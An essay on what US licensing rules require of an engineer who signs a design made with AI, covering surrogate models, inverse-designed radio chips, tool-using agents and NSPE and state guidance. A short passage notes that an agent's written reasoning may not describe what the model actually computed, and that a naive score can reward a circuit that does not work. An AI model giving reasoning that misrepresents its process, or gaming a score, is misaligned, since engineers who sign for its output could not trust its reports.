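# Signing for AI-assisted engineering designs that no one can fully explain

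## What does it mean to explain how a design answer was reached?

Engineering design turns a requirement, such as a floor for an office, into instructions that a builder can follow. In the United States, the law generally reserves this work for licensed engineers when a mistake could hurt people. A licensed engineer signs and usually seals the final drawings and calculations, and is responsible for them from then on. According to O'Beirne (2024) in *Responsible Charge an Essential Concept for Design Professionals*, the design firm keeps the contractual liability, while the professional liability falls on the individual who signed.

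Engineers have long left the arithmetic to computers. AI systems now do more of the job. Some propose a shape, some predict the stresses in it, and some run the whole loop of proposing, calculating and revising. An engineer may therefore have a design that passes every check but be unable to say how the system reached it. People mean at least four different things by "how it was reached", and what the engineer is missing depends on which one they mean. An ordinary floor beam can illustrate the differences.

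### A floor beam, from requirement to drawing

Infosteel's design guide *Steel Buildings in Europe* includes a worked example of a steel floor beam that spans 7 m and sits 3 m from the beams on either side. The engineer begins with a specification, the written list of loads, limits and conditions that the design must satisfy. For a beam like this, the specification might have four items: the span, the weight the floor must carry, the most the beam may sag, and the depth available above the ceiling.

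Then come the loads. The slab and the beam itself weigh 3.5 kilonewtons per square metre (a kilonewton is roughly the weight of 100 kg), and people and furniture add 3.0. The engineer multiplies each figure by a safety factor, 1.35 for the permanent weight and 1.5 for the less predictable imposed load:

1.35 × 3.5 + 1.5 × 3.0 = 9.225 kN/m²

Each beam holds up a strip of floor 3 m wide, so it carries 27.675 kN on every metre of its length.

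To calculate anything further, the engineer needs a model, a simplified picture of the beam. The usual one is a straight bar resting on a support at each end and free to rotate there. Real bolted ends resist rotation a little, and the model ignores that. The analysis is then a single formula. The bending moment, a measure of the bending effect of the load, is greatest at the middle of the span:

M = wL²/8 = 27.675 × 7² / 8 = 169.5 kNm

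The code check compares this moment with what a steel section can take. Suppose the steel yields, or starts to deform permanently, at a stress of 275 N/mm². Dividing the moment by that stress gives the section size the beam needs, a "plastic modulus" of at least 616 cm³. The IPE 300, a standard European I-shaped section 300 mm deep, has 628 cm³, so it passes with about 2% to spare.

Bending is only one of the checks on a steel beam. Structural Basics' *Steel Beam Design*, a teaching guide, also classifies the cross-section by whether its plates are thick enough to reach full strength before they buckle, then checks shear, lateral-torsional buckling and deflection. The American Institute of Steel Construction (AISC) checks every applicable way of failing in its published design examples, including those that turn out not to determine the size.

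Lateral-torsional buckling, in which the beam twists out sideways, depends on whether the concrete slab holds the top of the beam in place, which the arithmetic above does not cover. If it does, the beam cannot twist and the check is trivial, but if it does not, the same IPE 300 has roughly half the strength it needs, or less. Infosteel has a separate example, dated October 2009, for a beam with sideways restraint only at its supports. An engineer who does not know which case the designer assumed cannot tell from the bending calculation whether the beam is safe.

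Only the drawing remains, showing the section size, steel grade, position and connections. Choosing the 300 falls within the legal definition of engineering, although O'Beirne says pure drafting on a computer commonly does not.

### What the engineer vouches for by signing

The 2009 calculation sheet carries the initials of the person who made it and the person who checked it. Neither has to be the person who signs the design, who on a US building is normally the structural engineer of record. The Council of American Structural Engineers, quoted in the online building design guide WBDG, defines this engineer as someone who performs or supervises the analysis, design and documents and "has knowledge of the requirements" for the load-carrying system. Under the Florida Administrative Code's *61G15-31.002 Definitions*, the engineer of record also develops the overall design and its criteria.

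The most widely shared wording on signatures comes from the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), whose members are the licensing boards of the US states and territories. Under its *Model Rules* (2022), a signing engineer vouches for both the documents and how they were produced. Engineers may sign only documents that conform to accepted engineering standards and safeguard the public, and their seal, signature and date certify that they either did the work or had "responsible charge" of it. An engineer who neither did the work nor had responsible charge of it therefore breaks the rules by signing, even if the design is sound.

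NCEES's *Model Law* (2023) defines responsible charge as "direct control and personal supervision" of engineering work. The *Model Rules* set four conditions for it: the client must bring the request to the engineer or the engineer's firm; the engineer must supervise the preparation of the documents and have input before they are complete; the engineer must review the final version; and the engineer must have the authority to make any necessary changes, and must make them. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) asks for an engineer who is "actively engaged in the engineering process, from conception to completion", and rules out one who merely reviews the drawings afterwards. None of this is law until a state adopts it, and O'Beirne knows of no state that has adopted the NCEES text in full. NCEES's 2023 text defines a seal as just "a symbol, image, or list of information",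 but a proposal in its *Motions to Be Presented at the 2026 Annual Meeting* (2026) would define it as a representation that the engineer "is in responsible control of the sealed document".

### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish two kinds of checking that outsiders tend to treat as one. Verification means checking whether someone did the calculation correctly, or whether the design meets its specification. Validation means checking whether the model, or the specification itself, matches the real world. For computer models, *What is Verification and Validation?*, a leaflet from the simulation association NAFEMS and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, treats verification as a matter of mathematics and validation as a matter of physics.

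Bentley's *V.AISC 360-16 W Member Selection F.4*, a page from the manual of a structural design program, is an example of verification. It compares the program's results with a published AISC hand calculation for a beam that spans 30 feet under a factored load of 4.16 kips per foot (a kip is 1,000 pounds of force), which gives a moment of 468 kip-feet. Agreement between the two is evidence that the program calculates correctly. Bentley puts the hand calculation under the heading "Validation", although it is not validation by the NAFEMS definition.

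To validate the model of the 7 m beam, someone would have to load a real beam with real bolted ends and compare the measured sag with the prediction. The two will not match exactly, because, as NAFEMS observes, no laboratory can build the perfectly "clamped" end that a mathematician can specify in a line. NAFEMS also advises withholding the test results from the modellers until they have committed to their prediction, because people who have seen the answer tend to tune the model towards it.

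Specifications need validating too. If the tenant fills the office with filing cabinets, a load of 3.0 kN/m² may be too low, but the beam will still pass every verification against its specification.

### Solvers, neural networks and agents

One formula covers a single beam. For a whole frame or a curved shell there is usually no such formula, and engineers turn to a finite element program, the most common kind of solver. The program cuts the structure into many small pieces, writes equations that link the forces on each piece to its movement, and joins them into one large system:

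K u = f

Here f is the list of loads, K combines the stiffnesses of all the pieces, and u is the list of unknown movements. The program solves for u and uses it to calculate the stresses. Smaller pieces generally give a more accurate answer, so a careful analyst runs the problem with two or more piece sizes and checks how much the result changes. According to NAFEMS, the lack of such studies is often the largest omission in verification for solid mechanics. Nobody reads a million equations, but each one follows from stated physics, and another engineer with the same input file can solve them again.

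A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations with adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a program gives the network examples with known answers and adjusts the weights until the outputs are close to those answers. A network trained on thousands of beams that a solver has already analysed can estimate the sag of a new beam almost instantly. Engineers call this kind of stand-in for the solver a surrogate model. The network contains no physics unless someone builds it in. Anyone with the file can print the weights, but usually no single weight corresponds to the span, the stiffness or anything else an engineer would recognise.

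A language model is a neural network that produces text, and an agent is a language model connected to tools in a loop. The model uses the specification to generate a command, such as one to analyse a particular frame. Another program runs the command and returns the result to the model, which generates the next command, and this repeats until the loop ends. The solver that analyses the frame is as reliable as it is outside the loop, but its results apply only to the input the model wrote.

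### Four answers to "how?"

Suppose the answer on the engineer's desk is "IPE 300". How was it reached?

A reply might give the reasons for the form, such as why the beam is plain steel and why it is 300 mm deep. Perhaps the ventilation ducts left no room for a deeper one. Infosteel also works through a composite floor beam, in which the steel and the concrete slab share the bending. It spans 7.5 m and has to resist 172.13 kNm, almost the same moment as the 7 m beam. A reader could not tell from the two moments why a designer should prefer one form to the other.

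The reply might instead be the supporting calculation, which starts with loads of 3.5 and 3.0 kN/m² and finds that the beam needs a section modulus of 616 cm³ and has 628 cm³. This shows that the beam works under the stated assumptions, regardless of who or what chose it.

Someone else might describe the search, including which candidates it tried, in what order, and what made it stop. A very simple program's search could be described in one sentence: it tries the 18 standard IPE sizes from the smallest up and stops at the first one that passes, which here is the eleventh.

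If a neural network chose the beam, there is also its internal computation, the arithmetic on its weights that produced "IPE 300" rather than "IPE 330".

In a hand design, some of these are the same. The engineer divides the moment by the yield stress, gets 616, looks down a table and stops at 628. The calculation that justifies the beam is also its derivation, the route the engineer took from requirements and assumptions to the result. With an AI system, the justification and the derivation can differ. An engineer who receives only "IPE 300" from a network can write a sound supporting calculation in a few minutes, but it is a new calculation and doesn't show how the network reached its answer.

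Other combinations also occur. An engineer who takes over an old project may find a complete calculation sheet but nothing to explain why the beam is 300 mm deep. If the contractor then offers an IPE 330 instead, the calculation will support the swap, but the ducts may no longer fit. An agent's log may record a search through forty layouts, with a solver run for each, but not why none of them was a composite beam. A researcher who has every weight and multiplication on file has the full internal computation, but may still be unable to say whether the design relies on the slab to stop the beam from twisting.

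The internal computation may need to stay on the list for a network, even though we don't ask people for it. When an experienced designer glances at a 7 m span and guesses "about 300 deep", nobody asks for a neuron-by-neuron account of the guess. That seems reasonable, but colleagues can question the designer about the guess, and they know roughly what training and experience lie behind it. Engineers can't take either of those for granted with a network.

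### Knowledge that the signer may not have

Licensing rules assume that the signing engineer knows the work. The North Carolina board, NCBELS (2024), requires "full professional knowledge" of it. Virginia's rule, quoted by O'Beirne, requires "detailed professional knowledge" and a part in deciding which alternatives to investigate and compare. To meet that second requirement, an engineer must understand the reasons for the form, and perhaps the search, as well as the supporting calculation. Neither phrase about knowledge specifies how much the engineer must know about each of these. In 2025 NCEES adopted a position statement on the responsible use of AI, but both phrases suit an office where the engineer supervises other people.

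Even before AI, people signed designs without knowing enough about them. O'Beirne recalls an architect, the principal of a firm, who reported sealing documents for five to ten projects a week, and doubts that anyone could properly oversee that many. But in such a firm, someone else usually has the knowledge the signer lacks, such as the junior employee who chose a beam and can explain the choice. When an AI system chooses the beam, there may be no one who can explain it.

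This hardly matters for the floor beam. An engineer can redo the calculation by hand in a few minutes and learn most of the reasons by calling whoever is laying out the ducts. It matters much more with inverse design, in which an algorithm starts from the desired performance and searches for a shape that achieves it. The result may be a part that no hand calculation can cover and whose shape nobody chose. An engineer who signs for that part certifies the same things as for the beam, but may lack the knowledge that the certification assumes.

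## How do engineers end up with answers they cannot explain?

The engineer did all the work of designing the floor beam, using one formula and a table of sections. An engineer can instead have a machine choose the shape, calculate how a shape behaves, or carry out the whole sequence of choices and calculations. Each of these removes a different part of the explanation.

### Searching for shapes nobody would draw

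Radio chips show what happens when a program chooses the shape of a part. Besides transistors, a radio chip contains passive structures, which are pieces of metal that carry, filter, split or radiate a signal without amplifying it. Engineers usually make them from a few familiar parts, such as spirals and straight strips. They pick an arrangement, then tune it by experience or by slowly working through a range of dimensions, according to a Princeton group's early paper on the subject, *Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers*. Kaushik Sengupta, who leads the group, calls wireless chips "fundamentally handcrafted" in Princeton University's *Princeton will lead U.S. effort to design better chips for wireless communication*.

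In December 2024, Emir Ali Karahan, Zheng Liu, Aggraj Gupta and colleagues at Princeton and the Indian Institute of Technology Madras published an inverse-design method for these structures in *Nature Communications*. *Generated Chip Designs Work in Mysterious Ways*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the method's steps.

The method treats a structure as a black-and-white picture where each pixel is either metal or empty. A 0.2 mm square is divided into 10 × 10 pixels and a 0.5 mm square into 25 × 25. At that scale, a 0.3 mm square has 225 pixels and about 5 × 10⁶⁷ (2²²⁵) possible patterns.

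The target is a set of scattering parameters. A passive structure has ports where signals enter and leave. If waves of strength a₁ and a₂ enter a structure with two ports, the wave that leaves port 2 is

b₂ = S₂₁a₁ + S₂₂a₂

The S values are the scattering parameters, and they change with frequency. A filter that should pass one band from port 1 to port 2 needs an S₂₁ with a magnitude close to 1 inside the band and close to 0 outside it.

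A solver can calculate these values for any pattern from Maxwell's equations, the laws of electricity and magnetism, but it is too slow to run on every candidate in a large search. The team used a solver to make a training set of patterns with known properties, then used that set to train a convolutional neural network, a type suited to images. The network predicts the properties of a new pattern from its picture almost at once. Each grid size has its own network.

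A search program then draws 4,000 patterns at random, and the network predicts how each would behave. The program compares the patterns in a tournament, keeps those closest to the target, alters them at random to fill a new pool of 4,000, and repeats the process. Designing a 0.3 mm structure this way took about 6 minutes, compared with 21 days by traditional methods, so it was about 5,000 times faster.

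According to Live Science, the method treats each chip as a single artifact rather than a collection of existing elements. Nothing in this loop refers to a spiral or a strip, so the finished pattern comes with no list of parts or explanation of what each part is for. The researchers manufactured a handful of the designs, including antennas, filters, splitters and resonators, and measured performance close to the networks' predictions.

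In The Engineer's *AI confounds humans with improved chip designs*, Sengupta says of the results, "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better." "Them" refers to the random-looking metal structures. The team connects these to standard electronic circuits, whose transistors are as easy to understand as before.

Sengupta gave a fuller account in the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* in 2026. According to Toohey's summary of it, *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones* (2026), the group now trains a system to explore designs much as the program AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing itself, and a diffusion model produces a structure ready for fabrication in about six minutes. A diffusion model is a neural network that turns random noise into a finished pattern in small steps. Because it generates a layout directly, there may be no rejected candidates to look back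 on.

Published accounts differ on how much of the design work engineers still do. Toohey describes chips designed from scratch with no human templates, but Electronics For You's *AI Finds RF Chip Designs That Humans Miss* says engineers still define the circuit architecture and the AI works on the physical layout. Toohey also reports that the prototypes beat the best silicon circuits, while the Electronics For You article says they matched experienced engineers' designs and sometimes outperformed them.

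Work at the University of Southern California suggests that these strange shapes can arise without a neural network. Gruet (2026), in *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before*, describes a method by doctoral student Vinay Chenna and professor Hossein Hashemi that uses none. It starts from a readable shape, such as a spiral, on a grid that spans up to seven layers of metal. A program flips one pixel at random and runs a full simulation. It keeps the change if the circuit improves and undoes it otherwise. After thousands of trials, the spiral has turned into something like a QR code.

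Anyone could follow each step of that process. A log would list the pixel, the simulated result before and after, and the decision. Yet Chenna says the two "do not have any explanation for why these geometries work". Tower Semiconductor has manufactured the chips, and one group of power amplifiers reached over 30% efficiency at car radar frequencies.

Chenna avoided neural networks because one component can have 10³²⁴ possible layouts and the training data would take several decades to generate. The time is the stronger reason, because each training example needs a simulation and simulating many layers is slow. A network does not need an example of every layout, and the Princeton method worked on grids that allow up to 10¹⁸⁸ layouts.

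The same approach has spread to chips that carry light. In Harvard SEAS's *Algorithm-Designed Photonic Circuits Beyond Human Intuition*, researchers at Harvard and the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light report components about 500 times smaller than conventional ones, including mirrors that reflect up to 98.5% of the incoming light. Kiyoul Yang, who co-led the work, says the components are practical because the team wrote limits into the search, such as a minimum feature size and tolerance for manufacturing variation. Such limits have to be stated because a search optimises only what someone has written into its target. A human designer would probably keep a part manufacturable out of habit, even without listing that as a requirement.

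### Does nobody know why the chips work?

The Princeton chips became famous for being incomprehensible. ZME Science wrote that "no one really knows why they work so well". The claim was still circulating in September 2026, when Gautherie (2026) used it as a headline, *L'IA conçoit des puces que personne ne comprend, mais qui surpassent tout* (AI designs chips that nobody understands but that outperform everything).

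Taken literally, this is wrong. A solver handles one of these patterns much as it handles a building frame, with Maxwell's equations supplying the physics:

A x = b

Here b is the incoming wave, A describes the geometry and the materials, and x is the unknown field in and around the metal. An irregular pattern is no harder to write into A than a regular one. The solution gives the scattering parameters and the current at every point of the metal, and an engineer can plot that current. Maxwell's equations account for these structures, and the method could not have found them otherwise. Every example used to train the Princeton networks came from a solver, and the finished chips behaved much as the networks predicted.

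Engineers have no explanation of a field of 225 pixels that is shorter than the full simulation. They do have one for a stub, a strip of metal that branches off a line and stops. An open-ended stub a quarter of a wavelength long blocks the signal at that wavelength. At 100 GHz, the stub would be roughly 0.4 mm long on a typical chip. An engineer who knows this rule can say what the stub is for, predict that a longer one will block a lower frequency, and spot one that is the wrong length.

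Simulation can partly explain a design. An engineer could flip each of the pattern's 225 pixels in turn, rerun the solver each time, and map which pixels matter most. But the pixels interact, because the whole structure is only about a quarter of a wavelength across and a current in one corner affects the fields in another. Testing every pair would take another 25,200 runs and still miss interactions among three or more pixels. The results would be correct for this pattern, but they might not give the engineer a principle to apply to the next one.

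After nearly 30 years of designing such circuits, Hashemi poses a slightly different puzzle: "Can you explain why the computer's design is better?" A solver can confirm that the computer's design outperforms the human's, and by how much, without showing what the human designer had been missing.

The ignorance may also be temporary. *Can Language Models See the Circuit in Pixelated RFIC Passives?* (Sengupta et al., 2026) notes that researchers have hardly studied how these structures work. It cites recent measurements close to the surface of one pixelated filter, which found currents resembling those in stubs and in coupled lines, two strips that run close enough together to exchange energy. So at least one of the strange patterns may contain familiar parts. One filter is thin evidence, but it suggests that these designs remain unexplained partly because few people have studied them.

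Engineers can also ask for more conventional designs. Electronics For You describes a control in the later Princeton system that switches between highly unconventional layouts, for the best performance, and layouts closer to traditional ones, which are easier to analyse and debug. With that control, engineers can partly choose how opaque a design is, and they could specify readability alongside bandwidth and power.

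Of the four kinds of explanation, inverse design preserves the supporting calculation, which anyone with the pattern and a solver can produce, whatever program drew the pattern. It loses the reasons for the form. An engineer can say that the metal is there because removing it made the score worse, but that is true of every pixel, so it doesn't distinguish one from another. Someone can save the search as a long list of flips at USC or of pools of 4,000 at Princeton, but with a diffusion model most of the search is hidden in a network's internal computation. The USC method has no such computation to explain, but its shapes are still no easier to understand.

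### Replacing the solver with a learned model

In the 2024 Princeton method, the neural network was a surrogate model, standing in for the solver during the search. Engineers also use surrogates on designs they have drawn themselves, just to get the answer sooner. The designers of an offshore platform may have to examine thousands of combinations of wind and waves. At ten minutes each, 5,000 solver runs would take about 35 days, while a surrogate might do them in minutes.

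To build one, an engineer first decides which inputs may vary and over what range, then runs the solver on a sample of cases. In *Deep Learning-Driven Inverse Design of Doherty Power Amplifiers Using Pixelated Combiners* (2026), the sample was about 75,000 layouts on a 15 × 15 grid, for a structure that joins the outputs of an amplifier's transistors. The researchers expanded it to 600,000 examples by augmentation, which means deriving extra examples from existing ones. Training then adjusts the network's weights to reduce the mean absolute error,

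error = (1/N) Σ |prediction − solver's answer|

which is the average gap over all N values in the training set. After 300 passes through the data, the network could make a prediction in under a millisecond.

That average describes cases like the ones in the sample. *Inverse Design of Compact and Wideband Inverted Doherty Power Amplifiers* (2026) gives enough detail to show where such a sample has few examples. The share of the area covered by metal in its 5,000 simulated layouts follows a bell curve with a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 15%, so only about 19 would have more than 90% metal. The researchers quadrupled the dataset by flipping and rotating the layouts, but this doesn't change how much metal a layout has, so it added no new densities. If a search moves towards nearly solid metal, the network will still return a full set of scattering parameters, in the same format and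 with as many decimal places as for any other layout.

The beam shows how far off such an answer can be. Take a deeper section than before, an IPE 400, under the same imposed load of 9 kN per metre. The sag at the middle is

δ = 5wL⁴ / 384EI

where E is the stiffness of steel and I describes the shape of the section. The sag therefore grows with the fourth power of the span. Suppose an engineer trains a surrogate on spans up to 8 m and it fits them perfectly. Many common networks consist of straight-line pieces joined together, so far enough outside the data their predictions continue in a straight line. If this one carries on from 8 m at the slope it had there, it gives the following results, alongside a common limit of one 360th of the span:

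| Span | Sag from the formula | Sag from the surrogate | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 m | 9.9 mm | 9.9 mm | 22.2 mm |
| 10 m | 24.1 mm | 19.8 mm | 27.8 mm |
| 12 m | 50.0 mm | 29.6 mm | 33.3 mm |

At 10 m the surrogate's prediction is 18% too low, but the beam's true sag is still within the limit. At 12 m the prediction is 41% too low, so a beam that sags 50% more than the limit allows passes the check. A real network might be more or less accurate than this idealised one, but either way, nothing about the figure of 29.6 mm shows that it is a guess. Engineers can add a warning, for example by training several networks and flagging cases where their predictions differ, but networks trained on the same data can also give the same wrong answer.

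Staying inside the range does not prevent every error. In *High accuracy inverse design of reconfigurable metasurfaces with transmission-reflection-integrated achromatic functionalities*, Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2025) warn that sharp resonances leave "non-negligible prediction errors" in models of metasurfaces, which are thin patterned sheets that steer waves. A resonance is a narrow band of frequencies in which the response jumps. If a network is correct at 99 of 100 frequencies but misses a jump of 0.8 at the other, its average error is only 0.008, so the training score looks excellent even though the prediction is wrong at the frequency that matters. Jiang and colleagues responded by working out how the elements interact with the waves and using that knowledge to build a better dataset, which made the learned model more accurate.

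Training data can also come from a surrogate instead of the solver. *Efficient Automatic Design of a 2D TMD FET* concerns a transistor made from an extremely thin material. The researchers had 300 original samples, which they judged too few to train a network that predicts the dimensions directly from the desired performance, so they used a surrogate network to generate 30,000 more. The second network therefore learned mostly from the surrogate's output, which outnumbered the original samples by about a hundred to one. Any error in the surrogate could have been learned by the second network as real physical behavior.

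Searching makes all of this worse. *Surrogate-Based EM Design of RF and Microwave Components*, a systematic review, found that engineers in the field use surrogates mostly inside optimisation. An optimiser picks the candidate with the best predicted score, and a score can be high because the design is good or because the prediction is too high. If 4,000 designs were equally good, and the surrogate's errors were independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1%, the winner would on average look about 3.6% better than it is. A surrogate that is accurate on a random design can therefore be biased on the design the optimiser picks.

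Engineers can remedy this by running the real solver on the winning design, as the better radio-chip work does. The second Doherty amplifier paper compares the network's predictions with a full simulation, reports good agreement for the one structure built, and shows the prototype. The danger is that someone will decide the surrogate has been right often enough to skip the final simulation.

Without that run, the loss is almost the reverse of the loss in inverse design. An engineer who drew the beam knows the reasons for its form and remembers the alternatives and why they failed, but lacks the supporting calculation. The surrogate gives a sag of 29.6 mm but no steps from the load to the sag that an engineer could follow, and its internal computation is of little help. This is the easiest to repair of the losses described here, because the solver still exists and one run restores a calculation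 that another engineer can follow.

### Agents that run long chains of tools

A language-model agent can leave every step visible. Xu, Gao and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), IBM and Analog Devices built a small one to tune amplifier circuits (*SLIC*, 2026). Each turn begins with a text that lists the circuit, the targets, the latest simulation results and the edits allowed. The model writes some reasoning and proposes changes to component values, each relative to the current value. A circuit simulator then calculates the gain, power consumption, bandwidth and phase margin (a measure of stability). The loop ends when all four are within 5% of their targets or the turns run out.

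With eight turns, one version of the model succeeded on 87.1% of tasks involving the 35 kinds of amplifier in its training set. Another version succeeded on 72.6% of tasks involving six kinds held back from training, and up to 83.2% with 32 turns. On those same six kinds, simulated with a commercial manufacturer's process data, the first version succeeded on 49.9%. So the agent also does worse on unfamiliar tasks, but unlike a surrogate's errors, its failures show up as missed targets because the simulator recalculates every circuit. Zewe (2026), in *AI-driven technique could help engineers design analog chips faster*, adds that the model can run on a laptop, where a company can use its own confidential circuit data.

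Xu and colleagues argue that a language model lets engineers inspect and refine its decisions instead of treating them as the output of a black box. They are plainly right about the edits and the simulation results, which are on record. The written reasoning is harder to judge, because the model generates it as text that may not describe what the weights computed. The log can also show good scores when the scoring rewards the wrong thing. For example, a circuit that fails to amplify may use very little power, and a naive score would reward it for that. Xu and colleagues had to add a rule that withholds credit from such circuits, which they could do because they knew what an amplifier is for.

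In *TACS-RF*, the engineer Nagulu (2026) reports using a general coding agent built on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8. The agent operated the same commercial programs that chip engineers use for circuit simulation, layout checks and electromagnetic analysis. It "semi-autonomously" designed the blocks of a 240–251 GHz transmitter, including an oscillator, amplifiers, a frequency doubler, an antenna and the networks connecting them.

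Most of this is easy to understand. The oscillator runs at 60 GHz, the circuit takes its second harmonic at 120 GHz, and the doubler raises that to 240 GHz. A radio engineer could name every block, which nobody can do for the parts of a pixelated structure. The records may also be better than a human designer's. *From Prompt to Prototype* (2026) describes a similar workflow for a satellite-navigation antenna, in which the agent writes scripts for the simulators instead of clicking through their menus. The complete design then exists as source code, so someone else can regenerate it.

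An agent's log is hard to follow because it is long. If a project leaves a log of 2,000 steps, each with a command, a result and a sentence or two of reasoning, reading it at a minute per step takes 33 hours. A reader may understand step 1,900 but need to remember a choice from step 40 to judge whether that step makes sense. If each step independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a bad choice, the log has about an 86% chance of containing at least one. Simulation will catch some of these, particularly the ones that make the circuit perform badly, but it won't catch an error in how the agent set up the simulation.

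So an agent's written record keeps more of the explanation than the other two kinds of work do. It includes the full search and a supporting calculation for each block, which another engineer can rerun. The choice of familiar blocks shows some of the reasons for the design's form, and the rest are scattered through the log, if the model wrote them down at all. Only the internal computation that led the model to propose one edit instead of another is entirely unavailable. But if the signing engineer can't read the whole record, they are not obviously better placed than an engineer whose record has a few gaps.

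For a building, the troublesome entry could be a single readable line in an input file. An agent sizing an office's floor beams might record at step 12 that the slab stops the top of every beam from moving sideways. The solver would then run hundreds of times, and every beam would pass on the basis of that assumption. But some of those beams might border a stairwell, where there is no slab on one side and perhaps nothing to stop them twisting.

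## What must an engineer know about a design before signing it?

The agent's design for the office reaches the signing engineer with every beam passing, including the ones beside the stairwell. American engineering bodies have three different tests for what the engineer must do before sealing it. An engineer can satisfy one by checking the design and another by being able to reproduce it without AI. The strictest requires the engineer to have taken part while the design was being developed, so checking it at the end is not enough. NSPE's ethics board used two of these tests in the same case without fully settling which one matters.

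### One engineer, two documents

*Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice* is Case 24-2 of NSPE's Board of Ethical Review, which gives opinions on the conduct of unnamed engineers. It concerns "Engineer A", a licensed environmental engineer with several years of experience who is strong on technical matters but less confident as a writer. Client W wanted a report on an organic compound that had emerged as a contaminant of concern, with an analysis of groundwater readings from a site Engineer A had observed for over a year. The client also wanted plans and specifications for changes to the groundwater infrastructure there.

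Engineer A's mentor used to review the drafts but had recently retired. Engineer A used open-source AI software to draft the report and an AI drafting tool to prepare the plans. The drafting tool was new to the market, and Engineer A had never used it before.

Engineer A checked the report thoroughly, comparing key facts with journal articles, searching online for phrases the software might have copied, and rewording some passages. Engineer A then marked the report as a draft, sealed it and sent it without mentioning AI. For the plans, Engineer A gave the layouts and specifications only a cursory look and adjusted some elements to suit the site.

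Client W thought the report read as if two people had written it, but was otherwise satisfied. The plans had dimensions that did not line up, and they lacked key safety features that local regulations required. The client told Engineer A to revise them.

The board reached three conclusions:

1. The use of AI for the report was partly ethical and partly unethical. Engineer A was competent and had checked the text properly, but had put the client's private information into the software without permission and had left out technical citations.
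2. Using an AI drafting tool for the plans was not unethical in itself. Engineer A misused it by failing to keep responsible charge of the tool and its output before sealing the document.
3. Engineer A had no duty to tell the client about the AI unless the contract required it, although the board encouraged engineers to consider doing so when AI plays a significant role.

Two of these rest on shaky reasoning. The board treated uploading the client's information to an open-source interface as equivalent to making it public. But open-source software can run on an engineer's own computer, so whether there was a breach depends on where the data went. On disclosure, the board's discussion is stricter than its conclusion. In the discussion, the board compared AI with a human contributor whose work an engineer must credit, and found that AI's role in these documents warranted disclosure.

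The second conclusion matters most for a signing engineer, but it is ambiguous. The board decided that the report had stayed under Engineer A's "direction and control" because Engineer A had reviewed it thoroughly and edited it, all after the software had written the draft. For the plans, however, the board quoted NSPE's definition of responsible charge, under which a review after the fact is not enough. Engineer A had done much the same work on both, supplying the information and editing the software's output, and the clearest difference was how carefully Engineer A checked that output.

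The board wrote that the errors "suggest insufficient review", so perhaps a thorough check of the plans would have been enough. But the board also described supervision during the work when it compared AI to an intern. In that comparison, the engineer gives the intern guidelines and constraints at the start, then challenges and understands the intern's recommendations.

According to NSPE's *BER Case 20-02*, a 1990 opinion on computer-aided drafting relaxed a 1986 one "to not impose an impossible standard upon practice". The 1990 opinion let engineers seal plans they had not personally prepared as long as they checked them. The society's position statement on responsible charge, revised in 2019, is stricter.

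### Checking, reproducing and taking part

According to NCEES's 2025 position statement on AI (number 6.10), licensed engineers must assess AI outputs critically, "performing independent checks to confirm accuracy and reliability before implementation". The results should be verifiable, with clear documentation of the methods, data sources and assumptions behind a decision. Engineers must also stay within their competence and should understand what AI can and cannot do. The full statement is in the Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors' *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026).

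An engineer could meet most of this without knowing how the AI reached its answer. For the floor beam, a few minutes of arithmetic would be enough. However, the statement does not define "independent", which could mean a calculation done without AI, with a different AI, or by a different person.

The statement binds nobody until a state adopts it. Idaho's board sent it to licensees in January 2026 with a letter explaining that the statement was not part of Idaho law or rule. The board sent it anyway because it had noticed a national increase in AI-generated plans and technical analyses. NCEES expects more to follow, since the statement calls for each board to develop its own guidelines or rules.

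North Carolina's *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services*, which the state's licensing board (NCBELS) approved in July 2025, require an engineer who uses AI to "be capable of reproducing the output independently from any AI program". The engineer must also control the input data and keep detailed records of inputs and outputs.

The guidelines use "shall" for the reproduction requirement and "should" for much of the rest, but all of it is guidance. The binding rule, in the state's administrative code, forbids engineers to seal work unless they had responsible charge of it. The guidelines quote parts of that rule, including a requirement that the engineer be "capable of answering questions" about the decisions made. The reproduction requirement is not in quotation marks, so it appears to be the board's own interpretation of what responsible charge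 means for AI work. An engineer would still be unwise to treat it as optional, since the board also regulates the state's engineers.

NSPE's position statement *Responsible Charge* is also advisory, but its strictest point is law in Washington State. Under *WAC 196-25-070*, reviewing documents "after preparation without involvement in the design and development process" cannot count as direct supervision. The rule also requires a contract or an employment relationship between the engineer and any unlicensed person who prepares the work.

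That last condition shows how badly rules about people fit an agent. An agent can't hold a job, and a software subscription is a contract with the company that sells it, not with the agent. If an agent were treated as only a tool, like a calculator, the supervision rule would not apply, because the engineer would count as having prepared the documents personally. That is hard to believe of an engineer who typed one sentence and received a complete building design.

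It is more useful to distinguish arithmetic from decisions. NSPE's statement requires the engineer, or people under the engineer's direction, to make the engineering decisions. A solver makes none of the important ones, but the agent made one at step 12 when it decided that the slab would hold every beam in place.

### A model with 100,000 unknowns

Suppose the office has ten storeys and its finite element model has 100,000 unknowns. Each joint in a three-dimensional frame can move in three directions and rotate about three axes, so that is about 16,700 joints. Nobody could solve this by hand. If each unknown interacts only with others within 500 places of it in the list, eliminating the unknowns one at a time takes roughly

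n × b² = 100,000 × 500² = 2.5 × 10¹⁰

arithmetic operations, where n is the number of unknowns and b is the width of that band. At one operation every ten seconds, a person would need nearly 8,000 years. A laptop needs a few seconds.

North Carolina's guidelines allow an engineer to reproduce a design on a computer with an ordinary solver, because they exclude only AI programs. Requiring reproduction by hand would rule out designs of a kind that engineers have sealed for decades. It is less clear what the engineer must do on the computer, because "reproduce" could mean at least three things.

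The engineer could run the same input file through the same version of the program. The movements should be identical, except perhaps in the last few digits. This proves that the results came from that file and that nobody altered them afterwards, but the rerun repeats any mistakes in the file.

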